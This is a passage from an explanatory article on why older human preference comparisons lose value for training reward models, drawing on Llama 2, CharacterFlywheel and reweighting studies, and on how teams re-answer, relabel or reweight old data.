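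More labels on the old answers would not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data. The best approximation for a different set of answers is usually different, however many comparisons the team collects from the first set.

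Errors on the best answers do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, training boosts an answer that scores 1.0 about 12 times as much as one that scores 0.5. They calculate that a reward model can misjudge most answers and still be nearly as useful as a perfect one, provided it ranks the top ones correctly. Old comparisons are weakest exactly there. Most pairs of GPT-3 answers show what separates a poor answer from a fair one, and a current model rarely writes either.

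Nie and colleagues at Meta saw this failure with version 12 of their character model. The reward model scored it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. After its release, active users chatted 2.9% less. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta dealt with ageing by collecting new comparisons every week. Touvron and colleagues continued this through five successive versions of the chat model, retraining the reward model as the data grew.

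Meta also tested public reward models on comparisons of Llama 2's answers. SteamSHP, which was trained on Reddit votes, agreed with Meta's labellers on 52.8% of the helpfulness pairs, and OpenAssistant's model, whose training data included WebGPT's comparisons, agreed on 53.8%. Guessing would give about 50%. Meta's own helpfulness model did clearly better at 63.2%, which was still low because the two answers in many pairs were nearly equal. Its training data also came from Meta's prompts and labellers, so the public models' older answers explain only part of the difference.

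Even so, Touvron and colleagues kept the public data. They had started with about 1.5 million public comparisons, including 13,333 from WebGPT and 74,882 from SHP. In principle, the reward model only needed to score Llama 2's answers, but the team saw no harm from the older pairs and hoped that variety would make the reward model harder to exploit. WebGPT's pairs made up less than 1% of the public data, so they were unlikely to have a visible effect either way.

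### How fast accuracy falls

The clearest measurements come from *CharacterFlywheel*. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the comparisons collected up to a given date. They tested each model on four batches, including any collected after its date, which it had not seen.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
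|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by 15 points within a month. On a second kind of data, from labellers' own chats with the characters, it fell from 60.8% to 50–51%, no better than guessing.

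However, its accuracy on the first kind of data did not keep falling. The September model did as well on the December batch as on the October one, which would be surprising if the data's age caused the drop. It seems more likely that each batch had its own mix of users, characters and answers, and that the reward model learned patterns specific to the batches it was trained on. Nie and colleagues also conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. Some of the 15 points may therefore reflect how similar the comparisons within a batch were.

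The last row is encouraging for anyone with old comparisons, because the December model did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. So the newer data did not erase what was learned from the older data. Nie and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping the labelling instructions almost unchanged.

A reinforcement learning experiment also compared old prompts with new ones. One copy of a model was trained on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, and another on conversations with earlier versions. People who used the first copy chatted 10.6% more than people who used the second. But each prompt was an unfinished conversation that included the chatbot's earlier replies, so the old prompts contained old answers as well as old questions. The result therefore can't show that the users' questions had aged. It also measures how much people chatted, not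 how good the answers were.

### New answers to old questions

If the questions are still useful, a team can have a current model answer them again. *Chasing the Tail* shows why the choice of model matters. The researchers took 5,000 medical questions from an existing dataset and generated two sets of answer pairs, one with the small Qwen3 model they wanted to improve and the other with the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs. They then trained a reward model on each set and used it for reinforcement learning.

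| Who wrote the answers in the comparisons | Win rate against a stronger Qwen3 model | Score on HealthBench, a medical test |
|---|---|---|
| The model being improved | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on the better answers gave worse results. Using both sets raised the win rate but not the medical score, and the researchers suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model to reward superficial features that GPT-4.1, which also judged the results, tends to rate highly. Gemini's answers were new, so this experiment isolates the effect of the answers' source from that of their age. Old comparisons usually have problems with both.

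*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found the same with reward models that reason before judging. Those trained on another model's answers, whether weaker or stronger, got better at judging similar answers but brought no gain when used in training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also concludes that a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. Answers from different models vary in features such as length and how the reasoning is laid out.

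However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that other models' answers helped more at an early stage, when the model still had basic preferences to learn, and that the model's own answers helped more later. The paper trained language models directly on comparisons in two rounds and varied whose answers each round used. The finding fits the results with Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, which were most useful as preparation for a smaller set of paid comparisons.

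Large developers now routinely collect comparisons on answers from their own latest models. The Seed1.5-VL team samples answers from its best current models and uses its latest reward models to suggest a ranking before people give theirs. This saves time, but a labeller who accepts the suggestion passes the old reward model's preferences on to the new one.

### Reweighting comparisons instead of replacing them

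Ackermann and colleagues found a way to get more from old comparisons without new answers or labels. They count a pair more heavily if the current model would be likely to write those two answers:

weight = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B).

If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. For long answers, these ratios can become extremely large or small, so the researchers shrink them drastically before use.

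A small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to summarise Reddit posts beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons. Retraining the reward model twice on reweighted comparisons raised this to 73.6%. A larger reward model replaced human judges throughout. The method also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the most recent model instead of the original one. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so only about a third of the gain came from the reweighted comparisons.

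The calculation requires the probability that the old model assigned to each answer. For most public datasets, nobody can work this out. WebGPT's released file, for instance, doesn't record which model wrote which answer.

### What a team can repair

Answers are the easiest part to replace, since a current model can write thousands in an afternoon. But each new pair needs a new label, so most of the original work has to be repeated. Re-answering 5,000 questions and comparing the new answers by WebGPT's procedure would take more than 800 hours.

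A team can also correct the labels and keep the answers, as Liu and colleagues did with millions of public pairs, but the corrected labels still compare old answers. How much this matters depends on what the label is about. Whether a quote supports a claim doesn't change when models improve, and DeepMind could reuse GopherCite's comparisons for Sparrow, a different model. A preference for the more complete of two sparse answers stops being useful much sooner.

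A team can also repair some defects in the questions, for example by removing duplicates and dropping questions that current models always get right. For questions whose answers change over time, Nakano and colleagues told evaluators in the Reddit test to accept any answer that had been accurate within the last 10 years. Adding the date of the post would have been more exact.

A team can give more weight to the few questions about Indian or Vietnamese weddings, but it can't recover the questions of people who never used the forum. Forum users were also writing to other people, years before they could ask a chatbot the same question, and may have left out things that other forum readers would understand without being told.

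The asker's purpose is lost in the same way. A language model can add a purpose to an old question, as in *RMGAP*, so that the labeller knows what the answer is for. But that purpose is invented, and only the person who asked could say whether it is right.
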